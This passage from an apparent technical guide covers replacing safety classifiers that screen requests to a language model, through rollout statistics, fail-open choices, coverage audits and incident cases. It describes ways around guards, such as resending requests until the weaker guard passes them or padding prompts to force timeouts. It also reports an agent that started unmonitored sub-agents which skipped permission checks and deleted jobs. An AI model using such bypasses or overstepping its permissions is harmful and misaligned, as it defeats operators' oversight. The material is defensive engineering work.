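Misses are much harder, because the canary receives only 5 harmful requests a day. The number needed to notice a rise in the miss rate from p₀ to p₁, with a 5% chance of a false alert and an 80% chance of success, is

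n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Detecting a doubling of the miss rate from 10% to 20% would take 69 harmful requests, or two weeks of canary traffic, even if the operator knew about every miss. Grave requests reach the canary only once every two days, so detecting the same change among them would take more than four months.

The daily flag count changes too little to reveal a drop in the catch rate during a canary. If the catch rate fell from 90% to 70% and nothing else changed, the canary would raise 59 flags a day instead of 60, and it would take about a year to detect the difference.

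Other machine-learning systems have a similar problem when labels, the correct answers, arrive late. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates checks that need labels from checks that don't. The system it describes can detect corrupted input data immediately but has to wait for labels before comparing two models' accuracy, and for a guard most of those labels never arrive.

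Running the old guard silently on the canary's traffic helps a little. With the guard from the 14-day shadow run, reviewers would read about 57 extra flags a day and find a new miss about once every five days.

Larger stages include more harmful requests for measuring misses but also expose more people to a bad guard. A guard that misses 20% instead of 10% lets through one extra harmful request every two days at 1% of traffic, 5 a day at 10%, and 50 a day after a full switch. If nobody detects the problem before the next stage, the stages only postpone the harm. Evidence about misses therefore has to come mainly from tests run before the rollout.

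Delay also does harm. The guard from the shadow run prevents about 11 more misses a day than the old one, so keeping it at 1% for two weeks would let through nearly 150 harmful requests that a full switch would have stopped. Sadeghian and colleagues tested their system on 13 data streams, and removing the canary improved the overall result on 11 of them when retraining a model counted no more heavily than one wrong prediction. But their calculation weighted every wrong prediction equally, and a grave miss may do far more harm than many false alarms.

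An operator who has to stop a new attack immediately can add a narrow rule while the new guard goes through its stages. *Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Cisco writes text-matching rules for new attacks because retraining a model takes too long. The team first runs each rule on stored prompts to check that it doesn't block legitimate ones.

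### Checking the results repeatedly

Operators want to check a canary often, but an ordinary significance test keeps its stated error rate only if it is used once. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions and tested for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. At the 5% level, one standard test wrongly found a difference in 64 of the comparisons and another did so in 57. A sequential test, which allows for repeated checks, made no such errors.

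*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) gives a sequential test for counts that an operator can apply to flags. Suppose the invented service compares its 1% canary with a control, another 1% of traffic that still uses the old guard. The canary should raise 60 flags a day and the control 100, so each flag has a 60/160, or 37.5%, chance of coming from the canary. Changes in traffic volume during the day do not affect this probability as long as they affect both groups equally.

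After x flags in the canary and y in the control, the operator calculates

odds = x! × y! / [(x + y + 1)! × 0.375^x × 0.625^y]

The odds show how much better the data fit some other share than the expected 37.5%, assuming every other share is equally likely at the start. The operator stops if the odds reach 20. If the true share is 37.5%, the chance of ever stopping is at most 1 in 20, however often the operator checks.

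Now suppose a configuration error makes the new guard flag 0.12% of requests, twice the intended rate:

| Situation | Canary flags | Control flags | Odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double rate, after 6 hours | 30 | 25 | 4.4 | Continue |
| Double rate, after 12 hours | 60 | 50 | 83 | Stop |
| Correct rate, after 12 hours | 30 | 50 | 0.13 | Continue |
| No flags at all, after 3 hours | 0 | 12 | 22 | Stop |

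The test assumes that flags are independent. One person could stop the rollout by sending 40 versions of a blocked request, so the operator should count only each person's first flag. With enough data, the test will also detect differences too small to matter. Lindon and colleagues therefore add a second rule that ends the test successfully once any difference is almost certainly smaller than a tolerance set in advance.

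Sequential tests can be fast when there are many events to count. At Netflix, one took about 11 seconds to detect a fault that stopped videos from playing, while the company's earlier tests would have needed 30 minutes or longer. Misses in a 1% canary are too rare for any test to work that fast.

### Splitting traffic by request or by user

According to InfoQ, Netflix has traditionally used its normal traffic routing to send individual requests to a canary, so the same user can get the new version on one request and the old version on the next. This is a bad way to test a guard because an attacker can keep resending a request that only the new guard misses until the new guard screens it. That takes about 100 attempts on average when the canary gets 1% of traffic, and two when it gets half.

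The attacker can also exploit the old guard's weaknesses, so with enough persistence they can get through any harmful request that either guard misses. In the shadow run, the old guard missed 10% of harmful requests and the new one missed 8%, but 14% got past at least one of them.

Assigning each user to one guard for the whole stage prevents this. An attacker may still open several accounts, so accounts that share a payment method or belong to the same organisation should go to the same guard. But a few heavy users can then dominate the results, particularly in a 1% canary, where all of a day's harmful requests may come from one person.

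A company's employees are a convenient first group of users for finding crashes, but they probably send few harmful requests and use the service differently from customers.

### Letting either guard block

For a limited time, the operator can run both guards on all traffic and block whatever either one flags. The shadow run supplies the numbers for the invented service:

| Per day | Old guard alone | New guard alone | Either can block |
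|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 10,000 | 6,000 | 11,714 |
| False alarms | 9,550 | 5,539 | 11,232 |
| Misses | 50 | 39 | 18 |

Compared with the old guard alone, the combination each day raises about 1,680 more false alarms (23,550 over two weeks) and stops 32 more harmful requests, or about 52 more false alarms for each additional request stopped. Compared with the new guard alone, it each day raises almost 5,700 more false alarms and stops 21 more harmful requests, or about 266 more false alarms for each additional request stopped.

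If the guards run side by side, every request also has to wait for the slower one. In return, a weakness in the new guard cannot let through anything the old guard would have blocked. This makes the arrangement a good first stage for a service where a single miss could be very serious. But it doesn't test what happens when the old guard is gone, so the operator should still phase out the old guard's power to block.

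### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A straight replacement switches all traffic to the new guard at once. This delivers an urgent improvement fastest, but a fault reaches everyone just as quickly. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers running its Falcon security software. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Withdrawing it after 78 minutes protected computers that had not yet loaded it, but those that had crashed still needed to be recovered. Ten days after the release, about 99% of the usual number of Windows installations were online.

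CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update whose detection patterns were defined with 21 input fields, although the software supplied only 20 values. The patterns were meant to detect attacks that abuse a method Windows programs use to exchange data. In earlier tests and updates, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches any value, so the software never tried to read that input. One of the new patterns required a specific value in that field. When the software tried to read the missing 21st value, it read beyond the end of its data and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking tool had passed the update because the tool was also designed for 21 inputs.

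CrowdStrike released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither practice applied to detection patterns, which the company treated as configuration data. For those, it relied on a stress test from March, the checking tool, and four earlier updates of the same type that had worked. None of those updates had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence about it.

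CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, made the software check for missing values, and began testing every field with specific values. It now releases detection patterns to a canary first and then to successively larger groups, waiting after each step and rolling back if problems appear. Customers can choose when and where to install the patterns. The company also hired two outside firms to review its code.

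A guard operator should likewise roll out new thresholds, policy texts and blocking rules in stages, even when the guard's weights stay the same. A staged rollout would have helped CrowdStrike because a crash is easy to see, but a canary would probably not have revealed detection patterns that missed attacks without causing a crash.

### What happens to traffic when the guard fails

A similar fault in November 2025 hit a machine-learning model that the internet company Cloudflare uses to score how likely each web request is to come from a bot. A database change doubled the size of a file that the model needs, and Cloudflare's systems automatically sent the file to every machine on its network (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). The model normally used about 60 input features, but the new file exceeded the limit of 200.

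Cloudflare was moving customers between two versions of its traffic software, and the same file affected them differently. The newer version returned error pages, while the older one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also blocked many real visitors. On most guards, a score of zero for every request would instead let everything through without producing an error.

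An operator has to decide in advance whether the service fails open or closed if the guard goes down. In one hour, the invented service would receive about 417,000 requests, of which about 21 would be harmful. If it fails open, all the harmful requests reach the protected model, about 19 more than usual. If it fails closed, it rejects every request, including the harmless ones. Failing open may be acceptable if the guard screens for insults, but not if it screens for requests for help with weapons.

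These figures also hold only if attackers don't notice or cause the outage. If very long prompts make the guard time out, and the service lets those prompts through, an attacker can bypass the guard by adding enough text. Individual requests that time out should therefore fail closed, even if the service fails open during a general outage.

Keeping the last working configuration is often better than failing open or closed. Cloudflare calls this failing stale, and announced in May 2026 that its systems would do it when they reject an unreadable update. They would fail open or closed, depending on the service, only if failing stale is impossible. For bot detection, Cloudflare chose to fail open because it considers downtime worse than letting bots through. A guard operator can fail stale by sending traffic back to the old guard. If neither guard works, switching to a less capable protected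 model would reduce the harm without shutting down the service.

### Returning to the old guard

The old guard can take over quickly only if it is still running and has enough capacity for all traffic. A blue/green deployment meets both conditions by keeping two complete systems running and switching traffic between them. A rollback then takes only a routing change, but the service needs twice the resources.

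SageMaker shuts down the old system if no alarm goes off during the baking period. Alarms for delays and errors don't detect misses, so a guard operator should keep the old guard for longer, preferably for as long as outside reports of misses usually take to arrive. Storing a copy of the old guard costs less than keeping it running, but the copy takes time to load.

Switching back may be the quickest part of a rollback. Cloudflare's first errors appeared at 11:28, and the company did not restore a working file everywhere until 14:30. Prince says engineers first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page happened to go down at the same time. The company's security systems also blocked staff from tools they needed. Cloudflare has since created backup access to 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 employees.

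Detection usually matters even more when the problem is a rise in misses. If the new guard catches 70% of harmful requests instead of 90%, and this lets through 100 more a day, a three-hour rollback adds about 12 misses, while taking three weeks to notice the problem adds 2,100.

To roll back, the operator has to restore the old guard's threshold, policy text and input format along with its weights, and delete any cached verdicts from the new guard. Storing each guard's weights and settings together as one fixed version makes mistakes less likely. Leaving the protected model unchanged in the same release also helps, since returning to an old probe would otherwise mean rolling back the model too.

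The next step after a rollback depends on its cause. Sadeghian and colleagues distinguish rollbacks for corrupted data from those for poor performance. After corrupted data, their system normally waits for the data to recover before it retrains. A guard operator can similarly restart the rollout after repairing a damaged file, but a guard that missed too much needs retraining and a new acceptance test.

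The operator should also look for harmful requests that got through in the meantime. This requires a log of which guard screened each request and, where privacy rules allow, the requests themselves. After an hour of failing open, running the old guard on the stored traffic would produce about 417 flags, including about 19 harmful requests. After a full day with the new guard from the shadow run, the old guard would flag about 5,700 requests that the new one had passed, of which about 21 would be harmful. The operator can't take back the answers, but can suspend accounts, warn people at risk and add the cases to the regression suite. The review won't find harmful requests that both guards miss.

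## Checking that the guard is switched on everywhere

A guard can't stop a harmful request that never reaches it. Catch rates measured before release don't account for such requests, because every test example went through the guard. After the rollout, the operator has to check that live requests go through it too.

### Design and operation

Auditors check both the design and the operation of a control, which is any rule or mechanism that reduces a risk. Suppose a company requires two people to approve every large payment. An auditor checks the design by considering whether the rule would prevent fraud if everyone followed it, and checks the operation by looking at actual payments to see whether two people approved them. Tests on harmful examples provide evidence about a guard's design, but evidence about its operation has to come from the live service.

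The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction in *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, a guide it has since updated. Assessors should check whether a control is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. *800-53a*, a set of notes on the guide, lists three methods: examining documents and mechanisms, interviewing staff, and testing, which means running the mechanism and comparing the actual result with the expected one. Testing matters most for a guard, because a diagram may show the guard in front of the protected model, and the engineer who drew it may confirm this, even though the engineer could have forgotten a server.

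### What a small gap costs

Coverage is the share of harmful traffic that the guard screens. It limits how much the guard can stop:

overall catch rate = coverage × catch rate

Suppose the invented service's new guard catches 92% of the harmful requests it screens, while the old guard caught 90% and screened everything:

| Guard | Coverage | Overall catch rate | Misses per day |
|---|---|---|---|
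| Old | 100% | 90.0% | 50 |
| New | 100% | 92.0% | 40 |
| New | 98% | 90.2% | 49 |
| New | 95% | 87.4% | 63 |
| New | 90% | 82.8% | 86 |

A 2% gap in coverage cancels nearly all of the improvement. At 95% coverage, the service no longer meets its requirement to catch at least 88% of harmful requests, even though the guard itself would still pass its tests.

The formula uses a route's share of harmful traffic, which can differ greatly from its share of all traffic. If people who want harmful answers learn that one route has no guard, they will move to it. A route with 1% of all requests could then carry 10% or more of the harmful ones.

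Replacing a guard can create gaps. Engineers may overlook a route that still calls the old guard, which leaves that route unguarded once someone shuts the old guard down. Or the new guard may not support a file type, and someone may exempt those files to stop the errors. The operator should therefore check coverage after the switch and again after retiring the old guard.

### Eleven months without a guard at Anthropic

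In a risk report published on August 14, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its guards had not run on some of its traffic for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the details. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic admits in the report that many vendors' checks could not have kept out someone seeking such weapons.

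The cause was a setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so no flagged exchange reached a reviewer. The design included a way to turn off the blocks, since Anthropic had stated in 2025 that it gave some users access to models without them. The setting was applied to the wrong traffic, which no test of the classifiers themselves could have revealed.

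Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent in those months for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 from neither. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but found a handful of conversations that could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

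The check of the red-teaming transcripts is the weakest part of this evidence. According to a footnote in the risk report, someone planning an attack could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of the vendors. Their requests would have looked like everyone else's red-teaming. A review of 30 of the 378 transcripts found nothing concerning, but at 95% confidence, up to about 35 of the 378 could still be concerning. The search also depended on Sonnet 5's catch rate, which is missing from the press accounts.

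The argument from short conversations is also open to dispute. As rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises it, real help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. But thezvi argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a single exchange could help a lot if an attacker is stuck on one step.

Anthropic concluded that the discovery meant an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its previous risk report, from February 2026, had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic now rates the risk at that time as low instead of very low.

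Two other failures in the August report support that conclusion. In the first, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an access key, and for about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. In the second, which thezvi recounts, filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of Anthropic's training data were misconfigured for several generations of models before anyone noticed.

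### Finding every route

An operator can check only the routes they know about, so the first step is to list every way a request can reach the protected model. Besides the main app, these might include older versions of the developer interface, overnight batch jobs, staff tools, vendors' platforms, and the backup servers that take over in an outage. For each route, the list should show which guard screens it, at what threshold, and who can use the route.

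Anthropic's risk report has a list of this kind for the monitors that check its staff's AI use after the fact (figures reproduced by rud.is). One monitor checks 25% of the potentially consequential actions that common coding agents take, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. Monitoring a small sample can reveal a widespread problem, but a guard that screened only 0.2% of requests would let almost all harmful ones through.

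New routes can also appear without anyone deciding to add them. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and were not monitored either. Anthropic found out only when one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

Comparing the servers' log of every answer from the protected model with the guard's log of every verdict finds routes that aren't in the inventory. Any answer without a matching verdict bypassed the guard. If 2% of the invented service's traffic bypassed it, there would be about 200,000 unmatched answers a day. The two logs need separate controls, so that no single setting can turn off both. The operator can also have the servers withhold any answer that has no verdict, so that a forgotten route produces errors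 that users complain about.

### Harmless inputs that the guard must block

Matching logs show that the guard returned a verdict, but the service might still ignore it. Antivirus software has a simple test of the whole chain that uses the EICAR file, a short, harmless piece of text that antivirus makers have agreed to treat as a virus. If a computer accepts the file without a warning, its protection is not working. NIST recommends this kind of test in a control reproduced in CSF Tools' *SI-3*, which calls for introducing known benign code at a set frequency and verifying both the detection and the incident report. On Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, such a test would have produced neither a detection nor an incident report on the first day.

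The closest equivalent for a guard is a nonsense phrase that it always flags. The phrase is safe to send even where the guard is off. But if a text-matching rule catches the phrase before the guard model sees it, the test will pass even when the model is broken.

The operator therefore also needs ordinary prompts that break a mild rule, with scores ranging from just above the threshold to nearly 1. If someone accidentally raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, the guard will still block a prompt that scores 0.99, but one that scores 0.6 will get through and reveal the mistake. If the guard always gives the same input the same score, the operator can also compare the live scores with those from the acceptance test. A clear difference means the live guard has different weights or receives the text in a different format.

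The protected model may refuse a test prompt by itself, so a refusal does not prove that the guard works. The operator has to check for the guard's own verdict and its log entry. The operator should also test each route with an ordinary account, because a test account may have different settings, and can remove the test inputs from the flag statistics afterwards.

One test per route may not be enough. Suppose 1 of 50 servers runs without the guard, which leaves coverage at 98%. If each test request goes to a random server, the operator needs 149 requests for a 95% chance of reaching the faulty one. Sending one request to each server finds it in at most 50 requests.

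### Settings, alarms and attacks on the live system

A script can regularly compare the live guard's version, threshold, policy text and list of exemptions with the approved ones. Exemptions need particular care. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* provides for manual overrides of a system's input checks, but restricts them to authorised people and requires audits of their use. A setting that turns off a guard along with its logging makes that audit impossible.

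Anthropic had a similar problem in incidents it reported in July 2026. Its models gained access to real computer systems because someone had left internet access open in an outside company's test environment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation, and is building controls to stop its own staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

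Alarms for missing flags work best when set separately for each route. The new guard raises about 6,000 flags a day, so if it stopped checking 2% of traffic, the count would fall by about 120, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. But on a route with 1% of traffic, the guard should raise 2.5 flags an hour, and four hours without a flag would happen by chance in only about one in 22,000 four-hour periods. A route with 1,000 requests a day would need almost 17 days without a flag to provide the same evidence, so small routes need to be checked with test inputs.

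The alarm should compare the number of flags with the number expected, because an alarm that looks for a drop would miss a route that has never had a guard. Anthropic's human-feedback platforms handled about 400,000 exchanges a day. Even if the classifiers had flagged only 1 in 10,000, they would have raised about 40 flags a day, so a single day with none would have been a clear warning.

Somebody also has to receive the alarm and know what to do. A US security requirement, STIG Viewer's *The application must notify the ISSO and ISSM of failed security verification* (2025), explains that if staff do not hear about a failed test, they cannot correct the fault and the system stays insecure. The NIST control in myctrl.tools' *SI-6 Security and Privacy Function Verification* also requires the organisation to choose a response in advance, such as shutting the system down or restarting it.

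People can find gaps that scripts miss. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. A similar exercise for a guard should look for ways to bypass it rather than prompts that fool it. thezvi suspects there is a good chance that people who say they got around Anthropic's classifiers mean they avoided them altogether. The testers should therefore have the same access as contractors, business partners, staff and ordinary customers.

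### How often to test

Hidden faults in rarely used safety equipment are an old engineering problem. A valve that should close when the pressure gets too high may be stuck for months before anyone needs it. In functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with such equipment, engineers reveal these faults with proof tests, in which they operate the device at regular intervals.

Suppose hidden faults arise at a constant rate r, and a test at the end of every interval T finds them, after which engineers repair them at once. If rT is small, it is roughly the chance of a fault in one interval. The fault is equally likely to start at any point in the interval, so it lasts T/2 on average before the next test. The share of time without protection is therefore

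unavailability ≈ rT × (T/2) / T = rT/2

Take a route that carries a tenth of the invented service's harmful traffic, or 50 requests a day. The new guard normally catches 46 of them. If one hidden fault a year switches the guard off on this route, the cost depends on how often the operator tests:

| Test interval | Share of time without the guard | Extra misses per year |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 4.2% | 700 |
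| Weekly | 1.0% | 161 |
| Daily | 0.14% | 23 |
| Hourly | 0.006% | 1 |

An automated test input costs almost nothing to send, so there is little reason to test monthly. Repairs take time, though, and the average repair time R adds to the total:

unavailability ≈ r × (T/2 + R)

If a repair takes a day, there are 69 extra misses a year with daily testing and 47 with hourly testing. Faster repairs or a quick rollback to the old guard would then help more than further testing.

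Faults that the test can't detect may matter even more. Suppose sending a nonsense phrase every hour reveals 80% of faults, and only a full yearly check reveals the rest, such as a wrong threshold. Those remaining 20% of faults would alone leave the route with a faulty guard about 10% of the time. Adding a daily test that can detect a wrong threshold would reduce this far more than sending the phrase every minute.

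The fault rate is hard to estimate. NIST advises organisations to base failure rates on their own installation rather than an industry average, but a single operator may have little history. By the rule of three, two years of daily tests without a fault are still compatible with up to 1.5 faults a year.

Many faults in a guard come from changes to software or settings, rather than arising at a constant rate as they might in a slowly rusting valve. The operator should therefore run the tests after every change as well as on a schedule. The formula also assumes that the guard was working at the start. On Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, the guard had never worked, and a test on the day the classifiers went live could have ended the gap after about 400,000 exchanges instead of 133 million.

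## The acceptance record and what existing rules require

When an operator is ready to switch guards, the evidence is spread over test logs, reviewers' notes and monitoring pages. An acceptance record collects it in one document so that someone who took no part in the tests can see why the operator made the decision and repeat the work.

### A filled-in record

For the invented service, the record might look like this just before the staged rollout:

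| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Versions | Old guard 4.1, threshold 0.50. New guard 5.0, threshold 0.37, policy text 12. Fingerprints of both sets of weights attached |
| Criterion | Loss in catch rate below 2 points for grave and for mild harms; miss rate below 12%; 0.06% of traffic flagged. Fixed March 1, 2027, before the first test. No other candidates tested |
| Test examples | 2,200 grave and 2,200 mild: 1,100 from production (250 of them missed by the old guard), 1,300 from red-teaming, 800 from experts, 1,200 synthetic |
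| Grave harms | Old guard caught 1,980, new guard 1,972. Upper bound on the loss: 1.5 points |
| Mild harms | Old guard caught 1,980, new guard 2,038. Upper bound on the loss: below zero |
| Miss rate | 7.7% when weighted by live traffic. Upper bound: 8.5% |
| New misses | 212, listed by number; 125 are in code |
| Regression suite | Passed all 20 must-pass cases |
| Adversarial trial | Ten testers per guard, 40 hours each. Eight got past the old guard, three past the new one |
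| Shadow run | March 22 to April 4. Flagged 0.06% of traffic; caught 6,450 harmful requests to the old guard's 6,300 |
| Coverage | Verdicts from all 14 routes and 50 servers. Check to repeat with test inputs after the switch |
| Known gaps | Text in code: caught 277 of 440, old guard 396. The old guard will keep screening coded text. Number of requests that both guards miss: unknown |
| Withdrawal | Return to the old guard if a test input gets through for more than an hour, or if one method gets answers to several grave requests |
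| Signatures | Guard team (evidence complete) and head of user safety (approved), April 19, 2027. Approval ends October 19, or earlier if the protected model changes |

The provider of a hosted guard can change the model without changing the product name, so the operator should store the guard's scores on a hundred fixed prompts along with the product name, for later comparison. The operator should take the criterion's date from a system that logs every edit, to show that the criterion was set before the results.

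Many people may need to read the record, so it lists the new misses by number, and the prompts stay in a restricted store.

The acceptance record needs a separate entry for known gaps. In the example, the new guard passes every part of the criterion despite its weakness on text in code, so a manager who saw only the totals would have no reason to keep the old guard running for such text.

Records of guards that failed the test belong in the same archive, so that a later team doesn't unknowingly retest one and accept it because it passed by chance.

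### Who may approve the new guard

The team that built or chose the new guard knows it best, and in a small company it may be the only team that understands the results. But it also makes many small decisions that affect the outcome, such as which disputed labels to recheck, and it has usually spent months hoping the guard will pass.

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in cars, requires reviewers to be more independent as the danger grows. At the lower levels, it can be enough for the reviewer to be someone other than the person who did the work. At the highest level, the safety assessor must be independent of the responsible department's management, budget and authority to release the product. IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard, similarly raises the requirement from an independent person to an independent department, then to an independent organisation.

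A guard operator could use a similar scale. A colleague with a different manager could approve a guard that screens for insults. For a guard that screens for requests for help with weapons, the approver should come from outside the department and should not manage a budget that would benefit from a cheaper guard. The builders can run most of the tests and write the record, but someone else should hold the sealed examples and sign the record.

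An independent approver can be biased in the other direction. Someone who is blamed for misses, but never for false alarms or delays, has a reason to reject every new guard, even one better than the old one. Fixing the criterion in advance helps here too, because the approver then has to explain rejecting a guard that met it.

Outside auditors are further from the builders, but the company pays them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both pieces come from people in the audit business, who could gain from stricter rules. The problem is still real, because a company that can choose any auditor can choose an undemanding one. An auditor who relies on the builders' test examples will also miss whatever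 those examples leave out.

### Replacing a guard that is already failing

In the example, seven weeks pass between fixing the criterion and signing the record. Suppose again that 100 of the 500 daily harmful requests switch to a method the old guard never catches. Its misses would rise from 50 to 140 a day, letting through about 4,400 extra harmful requests over the seven weeks.

This is a serious argument for accepting less evidence in an emergency. If a new guard catches 90 of the 100 requests that use the method, it does worse than the failing guard only if it misses more than 32.5% of the other 400. A test on 50 random examples of those other requests can rule that out at 95% confidence if the guard misses 10 or fewer. A guard with a true miss rate of 10% would pass 99% of the time.

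A guard that passes the small test may still miss 20% of the other requests, up from 10% with the old guard. The comparison also gives serious and mild misses equal weight.

In many emergencies, however, the operator can run the new guard beside the old one and let either block a request, so nothing the old guard catches gets through. There would then be at most 50 misses a day, 10 from the new method and up to 40 from other requests. If the new guard ran alone and missed 20% of the other requests, there would be 90 misses a day. Before switching on the second guard, the operator has to check its speed, stability and false alarms, which takes hours or days. The longer tests can wait until the operator wants to remove the old guard.

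Adding a second guard helps only if the emergency is that the old guard is missing harmful content. It doesn't stop the old guard from blocking thousands of harmless requests or crashing the service. The operator may also be unable to run both guards, perhaps because the provider is withdrawing the old one or the service lacks the computing capacity. In these cases, a quick replacement may be the least bad choice. The operator can still require the new guard to pass the must-pass cases and the 50-example test, and can run a canary for a few hours to catch the kind of crash that CrowdStrike's update caused.

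An emergency approval should expire on a fixed date, perhaps after 30 days, unless the new guard has passed the full test by then. It should also include the evidence that the old guard is failing, because teams that find the full test slow have an incentive to call a replacement urgent.

### Rules for changing medical software

A manufacturer of medical software generally needs new authorisation from the FDA before making a significant change. If the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, the FDA can authorise certain future changes, and the tests for them, along with the original device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA reissued this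 guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

The manufacturer sets acceptance criteria in advance, includes them in the protocol, and links each planned change to a specific test. It keeps test data separate from training and tuning data. It also explains how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that the results reflect current patients. If the manufacturer departs from the protocol when making a planned change, it will probably need new authorisation.

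US law also limits biocreep, the build-up of small losses over successive replacements. Many new devices reach the market by comparison with an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. The changed version can become the standard once the FDA has cleared it in a later application, so the limit is not permanent.

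A guard operator could write a similar plan for routine changes, such as monthly retraining or small threshold adjustments. The plan would be less useful against new attacks, because the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes, and an operator can't specify in advance what an undiscovered attack will require. The FDA also recommends publishing a summary of the test methods and performance requirements. This is riskier for a guard than for a device that detects tumours, because attackers can study a published test for weaknesses. An operator can publish the criterion but should keep the examples and known gaps private.

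### Modification and field experience in functional safety

Under IEC 61508, a change to a safety system starts with an authorised request that gives the reason for the change and the hazards it may affect. Engineers then analyse the change's impact, return to the development stage it affects, and repeat the necessary work and tests from there. They also log the change. ISO 26262 has a similar sequence for cars. For a guard model, the impact analysis should cover edits to thresholds, policy texts and exemptions as well as new weights.

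Both standards also accept field experience as evidence, in what they call a "proven in use" argument. IEC 61508 allows this only for a specific configuration that has operated under the same or very similar conditions, and only if people detected and reported its failures. ISO 26262 requires a component to have run for a minimum period without a reported incident that could have made the car unsafe, from about 12 million hours at the lowest of its four risk levels to about 1.2 billion at the highest.

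These figures come from the same kind of calculation as the rule of three, but at 70% confidence instead of 95%, which replaces the 3 in the formula with 1.2. By that standard, a guard would need 120 examples without a miss, instead of 299, to show a miss rate below 1%.

Field experience is weak evidence of a guard's catch rate, however, because most misses leave no trace, whereas a failed brake controller usually does. Conditions of use also change as attackers adapt, so a guard can become less effective the longer it is in service. Past operation is still good evidence about crashes, delays and flag rates.

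### What AI rules require of a guard change

The main AI rules apply to companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models. The table gives the requirements most relevant to a guard:

| Rule | Relevant requirements | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks; companies that sign the voluntary code also keep a risk report up to date | Duties began in August 2025 |
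| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same as California's | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Largely the same, plus annual independent audits | From January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| US accord (voluntary) | Internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee | Team and auditor by December 31, 2026; minimum control standards by January 31, 2027 |

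None of these rules sets a maximum miss rate for guards or a minimum number of test examples. IEC 61508, by contrast, sets maximum failure rates. Even its lowest level requires a rarely used safety function to fail on fewer than 1 in 10 demands. The invented service's old guard, with its 10% miss rate, would narrowly miss that requirement.

The state laws also leave out many guards. Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws' main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and concern catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons that could kill dozens of people. The laws generally don't cover a company that runs a chat service on someone else's model, or a guard that only screens for insults.

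Even for a company that the laws cover, it is unclear whether replacing a guard counts as substantially modifying a model, because the guard may be separate software. California lets developers explain in their frameworks how they decide what counts as a substantial modification. If the replacement leads to a material change in the framework, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

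Under the EU code, developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin. They update their risk report when they have good grounds to believe the reasons for accepting a risk no longer hold. A large fall in a guard's catch rate could meet that condition, but only if the developer had tested for it. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, changes that the original assessment covered in advance do not require a new assessment, much as under the FDA's plans.

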